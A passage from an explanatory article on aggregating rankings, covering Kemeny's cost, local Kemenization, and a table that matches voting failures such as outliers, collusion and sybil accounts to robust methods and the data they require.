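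Kemeny's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. Eight items have 40,320 possible orders, but 20 items have more than two quintillion, and no known algorithm is fast in every case. Local Kemenization is a faster substitute. It starts from another method's order and swaps two neighbours whenever a majority prefers the lower one, until no such pair remains. In tests by van Elst and colleagues, applying it to the Borda or Copeland order produced a result as good as Kemeny's in nearly every trial.

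The choice of method may make no difference on real data. Borda, Copeland and Kemeny all gave the same order for both the sushi rankings and a set of votes from the Debian software project. One can also apply Copeland to ordinary pairwise votes, but every pair then needs enough votes to establish a majority, and few large platforms have that many for every pair.

### Matching the method to the failure

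Most of these methods need data that a platform has to plan for before voting starts, such as voter identities, margins of victory or randomly chosen pairs.

| Failure | Method | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| BT is false, and average win rate is an acceptable goal | Ranking by win counts | Randomly chosen pairs, with many opponents per item |
| Some reported margins are random outliers | Sync-Rank | Numerical differences as well as winners |
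| A few pairs are wholly wrong | Pruning pairs in inconsistent loops | A graph with no weak links, and many votes per pair |
| A few entries in a full table are wrong | Robust principal component analysis | Votes on nearly every pair, with few unanimous results |
| BT is true, but some pairs are over-represented | Maximum-likelihood fit, or Rank Centrality with reweighted pairs | A connected graph |
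| Some voters are careless or flip their answers | A reliability model such as Crowd-BT | Voter identities, and dozens of votes each on lopsided pairs |
| A minority of voters collude | Byzantine Spectral Ranking | Identified voters who each compare one item with many assigned opponents |
| One attacker opens many accounts | Logins, rate limits, vote screening and capped influence | Account records, and a real cost for each new account |
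| Some full rankings are contaminated | Copeland, Kemeny or local Kemenization | A ranking of every item from every voter |
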